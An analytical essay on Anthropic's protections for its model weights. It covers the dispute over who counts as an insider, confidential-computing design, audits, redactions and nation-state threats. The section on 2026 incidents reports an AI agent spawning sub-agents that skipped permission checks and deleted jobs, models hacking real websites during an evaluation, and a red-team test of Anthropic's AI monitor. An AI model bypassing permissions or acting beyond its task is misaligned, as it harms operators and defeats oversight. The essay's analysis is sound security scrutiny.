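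He did not think using these data centres was very reckless. He had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically aggressive, and he wasn't sure that good security at AI companies was good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, a company has less reason to spend $100 billion on training one. Thieves could also find out whether a secretive company had built something dangerous. He mainly cared whether the RSP meant anything, because people who doubted it could push for rules that didn't rely on companies' promises.

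Theft by a cloud company would also add little to the danger that ASL-3 is meant to reduce. A company that stole Claude to improve its own products would have strong reason to keep the copy secret. The beginners who Anthropic fears might build a weapon would get the model only if it then leaked or was stolen from that company.

Habryka's postscript about Microsoft describes a more serious danger. He believed that its data centres were much less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now get the weights. He stressed that he was not confident of this, and he gave no technical evidence. If he was right, criminals could take the weights without help from anyone at Microsoft, so the standard's exclusion of insiders would not excuse the failure.

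### Anthropic's two answers

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named, and agreed that making one would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. He accepted that, if so, Anthropic was complying on this point. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the amendment of 14 May, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed his concern.

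Clinton replied publicly that the protections at the hosts meet the standard, which addresses the worry about outside criminals breaking into Microsoft. He later replied that the standard doesn't cover theft by the host's own people, which leaves open whether they could succeed.

Holden Karnofsky, the employee who justified the insider exclusion in the comments on Habryka's post, made the second defence in public. He considered Habryka's scenario out of scope because he counted people with access at a host company as insiders too. He also did not think these companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would agree to such theft until AI was far more capable.

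The hosts would have a lot to lose by stealing the weights. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and a cloud company caught stealing from one customer would alarm all the others. Habryka replied that leading AI models were worth hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, and that businesses had broken the law for much less. These points help to judge how much the risk matters, but not whether Anthropic's policy covers it.

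### Whether a host's employee is an insider

Habryka thought "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He had discussed the policy with roughly five to fifteen people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and reported that none of those outside Anthropic read it as Karnofsky did. Karnofsky looked up "insider risk" and found a page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support his broader reading. Another participant searched RAND's report on securing weights. The report once gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are others, but almost everywhere else it mentions only employees.

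Karnofsky's category makes sense as a description of the security problem, because an Amazon administrator with access to a server poses much the same difficulty as an Anthropic administrator with the same access. But the policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. Its footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy covers partners separately, under third-party environments. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

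The disagreement affects how many people the standard excludes. Habryka estimated that it excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people under Karnofsky's reading, whereas Habryka and others had expected 50 to 100. If each person again has a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a theft is less than 1% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. Anthropic's argument that few people could steal a model is much weaker if the larger estimate is right.

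Karnofsky rejected the larger estimate, saying he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that what mattered was who could reach the machines, whether or not they were authorised, since a thief is by definition willing to do unauthorised things.

Karnofsky read the exclusion more narrowly, counting only people with authorised access to the weights as sophisticated insiders. Under that reading, Habryka's argument applies again, because Anthropic would have to be protected against a data centre manager who can walk up to a server but has no authority to access the weights. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he was not confident.

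| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | People at the hosts whom the standard excludes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems (Habryka) | None | Anthropic has to withstand a theft by the host itself |
| Anyone with access to the systems, at any company (the footnote's wording, applied to hosts) | Possibly thousands, including technicians | A theft by those people would not breach the standard |
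| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, at any company (Karnofsky's clarification) | Probably few | Anthropic has to withstand technicians and managers without that authority |

The middle reading oddly requires Anthropic to stop an espionage team at a carmaker, which has little use for Claude and no access to it, but not the host's own staff, who have the best opportunity. Habryka asked whether, on the same logic, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of rival companies without breaching its policy if they promised not to use them. Their promise would not be enough, because Anthropic would still have to document how those companies would keep other thieves out.

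Habryka wanted Anthropic to fix the policy by adding an explicit exception for the major cloud companies. Failing that, he suggested replacing the word "insider" or at least defining it. An exception would make the promise weaker but easier to understand, and it would match how Karnofsky and apparently Clinton already understood the promise.

### Confidential computing

Anthropic could make the dispute much less important by preventing the hosts from reading the weights. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features intended to do this. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, published a design for applying them to AI models.

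The host's machine creates a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of memory that other programs cannot read. Even the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, cannot read it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and turns off the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch a program run.

Anthropic also needs to know that an enclave is genuine before trusting it with the weights. As the machine starts, its security hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software the machine loads. The hardware signs this fingerprint with a secret key to produce an attestation, which others can check to confirm what is running. If someone has altered the program to copy the weights elsewhere, its fingerprint will not match the one Anthropic approved.

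The host stores only encrypted weights, and a separate key management system holds the decryption key. To get the key, the enclave sends that system its attestation and a temporary public key. The system checks the signature and the fingerprints, then encrypts the weights' key so that only that enclave can decrypt it. If the host secretly sends the encrypted weights to another machine, as in Habryka's example, that machine cannot produce the right attestation and gets no key.

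This works only if the approved program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all the parties inspect its source code and then each build it independently. If the results are identical, nobody has added code during the build. Anthropic must also withdraw permission from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start an outdated enclave with a known flaw, receive the key legitimately and use the flaw to take the weights.

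### Who holds the key

The most convenient place to keep the key is the host's own key management service. But the host controls that service and could bypass its rules to decrypt the weights. An outsider who takes over Anthropic's administrator account with the host might also decrypt them, by editing the rules to grant themselves access. This arrangement is nearly useless in Habryka's scenario, where the host is the company Anthropic is trying to keep out.

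Anthropic could instead keep the key on its own machine. The host could then no longer change the rules, but Anthropic would have to build a secure key system, check attestations correctly and protect the connection between the two companies. A third option is to create the key inside an enclave and keep it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this option. Such a system is harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

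### What a host could still do

AI chips complicate the design because the weights have to travel between them and the main processor. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can create their own protected environment and receive the weights encrypted. With other chips, the main processor's enclave has to be extended to include them. The weights then cross the connection unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge is "not airtight".

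Their paper treats the AI chip as a single device and does not cover the links between chips. This is a large omission for a model split across several chips, because those chips constantly exchange data.

Enclaves can also have flaws, and someone with physical access has more ways to exploit them. In a cold boot attack, for example, a thief restarts the machine or removes its memory quickly enough to read the data still there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such attacks among the risks that come with the hardware. Memory encryption makes them harder, but RAND recommends specific protection against physical attacks at SL4.

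The signatures are only as trustworthy as the company that controls the hardware. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system so that its own staff have no way to log in to customers' machines, and the security firm NCC Group checked the design. This is good evidence that a rogue technician could not get in, but weaker evidence that Habryka's executive could not, because the executive could in principle order the people who make the hardware to sign a false attestation. That would take many more people than a visit to a server room, and any of them could expose it.

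### What Anthropic has disclosed since

The paper describes a reference design and not the systems Anthropic uses. In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable security controls for its weights, and confidential computing was not among them. Several did concern the cloud:

- Rules in the cloud platform prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside Anthropic's secure area.
- Accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour.
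- The systems reject sensitive operations that come from an unapproved network, even if the person has valid credentials.

These measures make stolen accounts less useful to an outsider, but they protect much less against the host, whose own platform presumably enforces many of the rules.

Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its August 2026 risk report, according to ai.rud.is, but redacted caveats on six of them. It also warned that its systems were becoming easier to attack as it added computing power from providers with security of varying maturity. This gives some support to Habryka's worry that a new host could be a weak point, though Anthropic did not say which providers it meant.

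Anthropic may use confidential computing without having announced it, since neither list is presented as complete. An outside forecast, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services built on this technology by mid-2027. The author thought Anthropic was probably already working on one.

The meaning of "insider" remained unclear. Karnofsky had planned to argue for a clarification, but in February 2026 Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic recorded four new versions of the policy between February and May 2026 and listed no change to the term in its summaries of them. In August it still excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 and had not published a statement on whether an Amazon technician could be one.

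## Checking that the measures work

Anthropic decides whether it has met the standard. Outsiders can argue about which kinds of thieves the standard covers, but version 2.2 of the RSP gave nobody outside the company a veto over the release of Claude Opus 4.

### How Anthropic makes the decision

Anthropic's staff first write an internal document, the Safeguards Report, describing the safeguards and arguing that they satisfy the standard. In one part of the policy, Anthropic says this report documents what it has implemented, but in the glossary it refers to the safeguards' "planned implementation" and "expected effectiveness". It is therefore unclear how much has to be working when staff write the report.

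The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. Before going ahead, they share the decision, the report and any feedback on the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They have to inform both bodies but don't need their approval. Anthropic also asks internal teams and outside experts for comments, mainly to improve its methods for next time. On high-stakes questions, the two executives will "likely" ask for comments before they decide.

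The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, both have some reason to say yes. Anthropic loses sales while a finished model waits for approval. The Officer also oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources, and is therefore partly judging their own work. Anthropic's employees are a check on this. Most of them can read a summary of the Safeguards Report, and a smaller group can read a version with few redactions. A security engineer who knows that a control doesn't work can check how the report describes it and report any discrepancy anonymously.

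Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the two executives to approve the safeguards again at least once a year, but Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, before the first year was up. Anthropic now assesses its safeguards in Risk Reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months.

In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised that an outside firm would review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures. The review was to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Safeguards Report existed and reached the board before the release, but would not assess whether a criminal gang could steal the weights.

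Anthropic has also argued less fully in public for its security than for its misuse safeguards. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic says it believes the misuse safeguards meet their standard, and refers readers to a separate report for the full argument. In the matching discussion of security, it lists planned improvements and maps its measures to the criteria, but does not say that the weights are "highly protected".

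### Plans for audits

One criterion of the ASL-3 Security Standard concerns audits. To meet it, Anthropic has to "develop plans" to audit the design and implementation of its security and to share the findings with management. It expected these plans to include three kinds of check:

- independent validation of its list of threats and its risk assessment
- an audit of a sample of controls, to see whether they work in practice
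- regular, broad attacks by well-known experts who have done well in hacking competitions

Anthropic could therefore meet this criterion on the day of the release without passing any audit. One practical reason for this rule is that auditors usually need several months of records to tell whether a control works in practice, and Anthropic's bandwidth control was still preliminary. If the standard had required a completed audit of every control, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or leave out its newest measures. The drawback of the rule is that Anthropic might discover a broken control only after relying on it.

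Even a completed audit can miss the gaps an attacker looks for. Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops and has exempted five from binary allowlisting. An auditor who checks 25 laptops at random has about a 12% chance of picking at least one of the five. An attacker may find an exempt laptop by targeting the engineers most likely to have asked for an exemption.

### The evidence from May 2025

Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's first design for its ASL-3 controls before the release and, according to Anthropic, made "important suggestions" for improving it. This is useful evidence that people with no stake in the design found problems with it. But Anthropic did not name the auditors, describe their suggestions or state whether it had adopted all of them. A design review also can't show how staff use the system. For example, two-party control might be well designed, but engineers might routinely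 use an emergency procedure that skips it.

Simulated attacks come closer to testing whether someone could steal the weights. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in particular systems, while a red team imitates a real attacker and tries to reach a goal by any route it can find. Anthropic used red teams to find gaps in its controls, and said that outside testers probe its infrastructure for weaknesses that could expose the weights. In October 2024, it also planned to have testers try to get into its buildings.

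A red team that reaches the weights proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence that none exists, because the team has limited time and has to avoid damaging the business. If a route exists and each team has a one-in-three chance of finding it, three teams will all miss it about 30% of the time. Anthropic published no results, so outsiders don't know whether any team tried to copy the weights from start to finish, how far the teams got, or how quickly security staff noticed them.

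Anthropic also cited four certifications and attestations, each of which required an audit:

| Certification or attestation | What the auditors examine |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the company's stated controls worked over a period of months |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a sound system for managing information security risks |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company has a sound system for managing its development and use of AI |
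| CSA STAR Level 2 | Whether the company's security meets a set of requirements for cloud services |

These audits give customers some assurance that a supplier is well run. SOC 2 Type 2 is the most relevant to daily practice because its auditors examine how controls operated as well as how the company designed them. But thousands of ordinary software companies hold the same attestation, and none of the four audits was designed to test whether a well-funded gang could steal several terabytes of weights. The audits also cover only an agreed set of systems, and the May 2025 report does not specify whether that set included the machines that hold the weights.

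SOC 2 compliance is also weak evidence that Anthropic had moved up a level, because Anthropic already expected "external validation like SOC 2 compliance" under ASL-2, the lower standard. Its description of ASL-2 also listed bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

The staffing figure of 5.2%, near the bottom of the expected range of 5 to 10%, shows how much effort Anthropic was making. At a company with 1,000 employees, that would be 52 people, and hiring 50 more people in sales would push the share below 5% without making the weights any less safe. Anthropic also did not define "security-adjacent" roles, so the share of employees who work on protecting the weights could be much smaller.

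Anthropic admitted that its controls had "exceptions and bypasses", and the certifications and staffing figure don't show how serious these were. Every large company has exceptions, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting to its own. It planned to improve "visibility of metrics" on whether staff resolved exceptions on time, which suggests that managers could not yet easily see how long exceptions stayed open. It also wanted to discover risks sooner after they were introduced and deal with them faster.

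### The ten controls listed in 2026

Anthropic published a list of ten notable controls for its weights three times in 2026. It first did so in an appendix to its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, released on 10 February. The report covers harm an AI model might cause by acting on its own, and expressly excludes threats in which human attackers play a central role. It therefore describes how the weights are protected but does not estimate how likely a human thief is to get past those protections.

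The Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026 repeated the list word for word. According to ai.rud.is, the list also appears in Appendix 6.4 of the August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July. The table compares the list's ten items with the measures Anthropic reported in May 2025. The details in the last column come from the February versions.

| Control listed in 2026 | Reported in May 2025 | Detail added in 2026 |
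|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Preliminary version in place | No rates or coverage given |
| A second person's approval for access to the weights | In place | Also covers "other sensitive resources" |
| Binary allowlisting | In place | None |
| Hardware security keys | In place | Keys work only with specific web domains |
| Device authorisation | In place | Only approved devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems containing the weights |
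| Limits on where cloud systems may store the weights | In place | Rules in the cloud platform enforce the limits |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Session timeouts in place, length not given | The one-hour interval |
| Network segmentation | In place | None |
| Central monitoring with detection of anomalies | In place | None |
| Rejection of privileged operations from unapproved networks | Not listed separately, but "context-aware access controls" may include it | The rule itself |

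At least nine of the ten controls existed in some form when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The 2026 lists mostly add detail about how the controls work. They include no measurements, such as how many exceptions remain, how often colleagues refuse a request for the weights, or how long a red team went unnoticed.

The 2026 lists leave out change management, the rules for code changes that were one of the four main measures of 2025. But Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the *Sabotage Risk Report* that it still followed these rules.

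None of the ten is a requirement. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic called the lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy "overly rigid". Without such a list, an outside reviewer has less to check, because it is easier to verify whether a company has a software inventory than whether it is "highly protected".

An unchanged list of controls may also protect the weights less well over time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects AI models to improve faster than defences do, which would help attackers. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes easier ways to use or imitate its models without safeguards. Passing a check in May 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same controls would work against better-equipped thieves a year later.

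### What Anthropic redacted

Both February versions of the list have one marked redaction, on two-party control. Anthropic cited "public safety considerations" but did not say whether the missing text describes a weakness, an extra safeguard or a detail of how approvals work. In the Risk Report, it also redacted the whole appendix before the one on weight security, including the title, so outsiders can't tell whether that appendix concerns security.

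According to ai.rud.is, the redactions in August covered caveats on six controls that Anthropic did not name. A caveat is normally a limitation, so if this account is right, Anthropic knew of limitations in more than half of its listed controls and thought those limitations too sensitive to publish.

The number of redactions may have risen from one to six for reasons other than weaker controls. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to require public Risk Reports to indicate where it has removed material, so some of the six caveats might have existed in February without appearing in that report at all. Anthropic may also have examined its controls more closely since then and found limits it had missed.

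Publishing the caveats would help attackers, but without them the public list describes the controls at their best. Readers cannot tell whether an omitted caveat concerns a rare exception or a large gap.

Under the July change, Anthropic has to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Having fewer readers makes it less likely that someone will spot a false claim, but it also reduces the risk that someone will leak the caveats to a person trying to steal the weights.

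### Incidents in 2026

The contractors who obtained an API key in April 2026 could send requests to Anthropic's models but did not access any weights, so the incident did not test two-party control or the bandwidth limits. According to ai.rud.is, they gained access through a data-labelling company's systems, not the service that Anthropic's customers use.

In October 2026, news emerged that the startup Cathedral had got into Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic says this intrusion did not reach the weights either. Getting into business systems is only the first phase of a theft. If Cathedral did not try to go further, the incident is evidence about how hard it is to get in, but it did not test the defences closer to the weights.

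In other cases, Anthropic itself failed to notice that a safeguard was missing. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons material blocked nothing in the traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, this traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web notes that the gap began in the month Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards.

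This failure was in the misuse safeguards and did not expose the weights. But the same two executives approved both halves of ASL-3 through the same kind of process. The February Risk Report listed the classifiers among Anthropic's protections while the gap was still open, and Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk for that period. So an honest description of a control does not prove that the control covers everything it should.

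In another incident, nearer to Anthropic's most valuable systems, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines that ai.rud.is described as having "very sensitive resources". Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents, and staff found out only because the jobs disappeared.

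Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked those agents, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive machines. A thief copying files would not have left as obvious a sign as the agents did. It is not clear whether the machines held weights. The case is an example of the exceptions Anthropic had admitted to in 2025.

The AI commentator thezvi (2026) describes another lapse in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to this account, in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI. Test environments are not the systems that serve customers, and may have much looser rules. But limits on outgoing data depend on knowing which machines can connect to the internet,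 and Anthropic was wrong about that for a long series of tests.

In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had found errors in its "training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes". It did not believe these errors posed a significant risk with that model, but said this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable ones.

None of these cases is a theft of weights. Not knowing of any theft would be only modest evidence that the defences work, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. To discover a theft, Anthropic would have to notice the copying in its logs, find the copy somewhere else or hear about it from an outsider, as it did with the contractors.

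### Outside reviewers

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should request one next time. thezvi's opinion of Anthropic improved somewhat after reading the report, because the company had disclosed alarming problems that it could have kept quiet, but this assumed that it had not left out the worst ones.

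METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI that speeds up research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised the rigour of Anthropic's argument and thought that a survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small. The review is a good example of what an outsider can add, but it was not about the security of the weights.

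A METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors AI activity inside Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, the employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The monitoring could help catch an AI agent trying to steal weights, but it is less relevant to a human thief who doesn't use Anthropic's AI tools.

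In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff access similar to an employee's. It is unclear whether this access covers the security of the weights, since most employees have no reason to see the records an auditor would need. To judge the protections, METR would have to examine the list of exceptions, the log of approved and refused requests, and the results of past red-team attacks.

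A full outside review of a Risk Report would cover the unredacted text as well as what the public can read. Under the July 2026 rules, Anthropic can divide the work among several reviewers, but at least one of them has to evaluate each part. Someone outside the company would therefore have to read the caveats on the ten controls, but reading them would not test whether a thief could exploit the weaknesses they describe.

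## Judging the measures against nation-state attackers

Anthropic never claimed that ASL-3 would stop a state that set out to steal its weights, as both its critics and defenders acknowledge. They disagree about whether Anthropic should have accepted this weakness when it released Claude Opus 4, and whether it should still accept it for the stronger models it now keeps under the same standard.

### The case for leaving states out

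The main argument is that a state has little use for a model that mostly helps beginners make weapons, because it already employs experts. Anthropic still reasoned this way in its August 2026 risk report, where, according to thezvi, it assumed that AI would not much change a well-resourced group's ability to make known chemical or biological weapons, since the group could make them anyway. thezvi mostly rejects this, because making a possible task much easier still matters. If a model let a state programme do five years' work in two, the state would gain a lot even if it could do nothing new. Anthropic accepts that AI could help even well-resourced groups with novel weapons, so the argument fails once a model can provide that help.

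Another argument is that a state that can't steal Claude may get a similar model elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is, the freely available model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation in August 2026. If that is right, a state could download GLM instead of stealing a model. It could also steal from a less careful company. If five companies hold equally good models and a state has a 50% chance of stealing each one, it gets at least one about 97% of the time. Making theft from Anthropic impossible lowers that only to about 94%. But if Anthropic's model is clearly the best and the state wants that one, the same improvement lowers the state's chance of getting it from 50% to zero.

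Greenblatt expected this reply when he criticised Anthropic's policy in May 2025. He answered that the policy was meant to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed something like it. Weak security at other companies would then be a reason for them to improve, and would not justify Anthropic aiming lower.

A better argument is that some protections would slow research. More guards and cameras would hardly do so, but a company might also have a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code a researcher wants to run on the weights, or cut its offices and data centres off from the internet. If a researcher starts 20 experiments a week and each inspection takes 15 minutes, colleagues spend five hours a week, an eighth of their working time, inspecting that one researcher's code. The researcher also loses time waiting. Some outsiders think that moving all the weights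 to servers able to withstand a state would stop a company from training leading models for months or years while it built the servers.

These arguments are fairly strong for Claude Opus 4. Even Greenblatt guessed that the models of May 2025 would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no safeguards. That is a terrible number, but he did not regard it as a threat to humanity's survival. It also covers every kind of missing safeguard, and theft by a state is a small part of that.

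### What a state could do with the weights

The first argument against the exclusion is that a state might steal Claude for reasons unrelated to helping beginners build weapons. It might want the model for its companies, its armed forces or its own AI laboratories.

Hacking is the clearest military example. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in its ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic therefore restricted the model to Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, and later released a public version called Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its classifiers block more requests. A state that copied the weights from the machines serving Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 without being invited to Project Glasswing and without Fable 5's classifiers.

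Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for hacking ability, so it does not require stronger security for a model on the grounds that it is good at hacking. Older versions listed hacking as an ability Anthropic was still assessing, but GovAI notes that version 3.0 removed it. A state could benefit from stealing such a model even though it already has skilled hackers, because it has a limited number of them and could run as many copies of the model as its computers allow.

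Greenblatt worries most about attackers who would steal the weights for AI research. He points out that ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, not just for the first model that needs it. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic set the two thresholds far apart. It required ASL-3 for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, but did not expect to need ASL-4 until a model could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI progress as a whole.

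Greenblatt guessed that a model just past the lower research threshold would speed up AI research about 1.5 times. He feared that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 until the speed-up was around five times. Anthropic could then legitimately protect every model in between with defences it had not designed to stop a state, even though each would be worth more to a rival government than the last.

A company may also cross a threshold before it notices, because it takes time to measure how much a model speeds up research. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to require ASL-4 security at the lower research threshold instead, though he thought even ASL-4 would not withstand a state that made a major effort. RAND's scale makes a similar distinction between SL4 and SL5.

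### A stronger model under the same security

Greenblatt's argument became less hypothetical in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2 and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company called it one of many exploratory versions it trains and tests internally without intending to release them.

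thezvi thinks Model 2 is probably the best AI model in the world. On a general index of ability it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month's progress by thezvi's reckoning. The difference was larger on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A state that wanted to speed up its own AI research would be most interested in that second result.

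thezvi writes that theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions and leaves nation-states out of scope. The objection is stronger for Model 2 than for Claude Opus 4. A model that only Anthropic's own staff use does not have to be on all the machines that serve customers, so the company could keep fewer copies in fewer places. Anthropic may already do so, since a common minimum standard doesn't stop it from guarding one model more closely.

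But isolating an internal model has a different drawback. Model 2 is useful to Anthropic because researchers and their AI agents can work with it quickly, on code and data spread across the company. Cutting it off from that code and data would make it less useful. Anthropic would be slowing its own research to keep a rival from speeding up, and it has a commercial reason to care more about its own speed.

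It is also getting harder to say how close such models are to the research threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, but with less confidence, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Axios reports that the company saw signs that models' ability to do research on their own was accelerating. Both reports fit Greenblatt's worry that a company could pass a threshold before its measurements show it.

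### What specialists have said

Few security professionals appear to have publicly assessed Anthropic's weight protections. Greenblatt says he is not a security expert, thezvi is a commentator, and GovAI's researchers work on policy. Security specialists have mostly examined the industry as a whole.

RAND gave the most thorough judgement in 2024. It wrote that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, sufficient security would require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", and that companies would have to start immediately. RAND did not inspect Anthropic's systems to reach this judgement, and the experts it consulted disagreed about what would stop attacks by the strongest states.

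RAND also judged SL5 impossible at the time, so Anthropic probably could not have had it ready for Claude Opus 4 a year later, however much it spent. Fairer questions are whether Anthropic should have reached SL4, or started earlier on work that takes years. The second question is more pressing in light of the SL5 standard that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues proposed in 2026, because their design takes years to prepare. A company that waits until a model is dangerous enough to need SL5 will have to run it for years without that protection or not run it at all.

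*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online article that discusses incidents up to April 2026, comes closest to a rating. It puts the security of leading AI companies, as a group, at broadly SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not attackers with a state's resources. This may slightly overstate the protection that Anthropic's formal standard requires, because ASL-3 excludes from its scope insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights.

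The same article cites a hacker's reported break-in to OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and the contractors' access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. By its account, the unauthorised group reached the model on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Nobody took weights in either incident, but the people involved had far fewer resources than a state, which could use similar security gaps as a first step towards stealing them.

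ai.rud.is is one of the few sources that discuss Anthropic's own protections in any detail. Its assessment appeared the day after the August report came out and relied on the redacted public version. The author found Anthropic's account of the growing difficulty plausible, noted that other companies face the same trends, and gave it credit for openly stating that theft by states was out of scope.

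| Source | Date | What the judgement rests on | Subject | Judgement about states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | Experts' views of attacks on a typical technology company | The industry | Companies need to invest far more than they were on course to |
| Thiergart and colleagues | 2026 | A proposed design, not an inspection | The industry | Stopping the strongest states takes special buildings and hardware |
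| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Covers events up to April 2026 | Includes publicly reported incidents | The industry | Leading companies are at about SL3, short of what states require |
| ai.rud.is | August 2026 | The redacted public risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic is open about not covering states |
| thezvi | August 2026 | The redacted public risk report | Anthropic | ASL-3 is not good enough for Model 2 |

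None of these judgements comes from a test of Anthropic's defences, so the best evidence that ASL-3 would not stop a determined state is Anthropic's own admission. The admission is believable because companies have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell from it how much effort a state would need. A defence that costs a state $50 million to beat is much better than one that costs $500,000, even though a determined state could beat both.

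### From ASL-4 to an industry-wide recommendation

In version 2.2, Anthropic addressed the worry about stronger models with the ASL-4 Security Standard. But as GovAI points out, Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, so it had promised a result without saying what it would build to achieve it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains ASL-4. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include state-level security, described as protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

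| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helps expert teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Probably about SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
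| Automates or dramatically speeds up the research of large expert teams | Finish "moonshot" security projects, and log and analyse all critical AI development | About SL4 against the strongest likely attackers, and protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

The top row supports Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, at least by Anthropic's own reasoning. That row is the closest successor to CBRN-3, and in it Anthropic asks the industry only for precautions against opportunistic thieves, while ASL-3 is meant to stop a wider range of attackers.

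Anthropic's current security fares much worse when measured against the bottom row. The company thinks developers with a model this capable should have a strong argument that stealing it would not make any team, even one backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also thinks developers should guard against their own most privileged staff, a threat ASL-3 does not cover.

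The recommendation of SL4 could change, because developers would set their security by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If the United States and China both joined such a regime and each could verify the other's compliance, neither would count as a threat to the other's models, and companies could design their defences against whoever remained outside. The reasoning is that a thief who would handle the model as carefully as its owner adds little danger. Without such a regime, the leading states are the attackers that matter most.

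### What version 3.4 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still recommends SL4 without unilaterally promising to reach it. But the thresholds at which SL4 applies are different, and this affects which models the recommendation covers.

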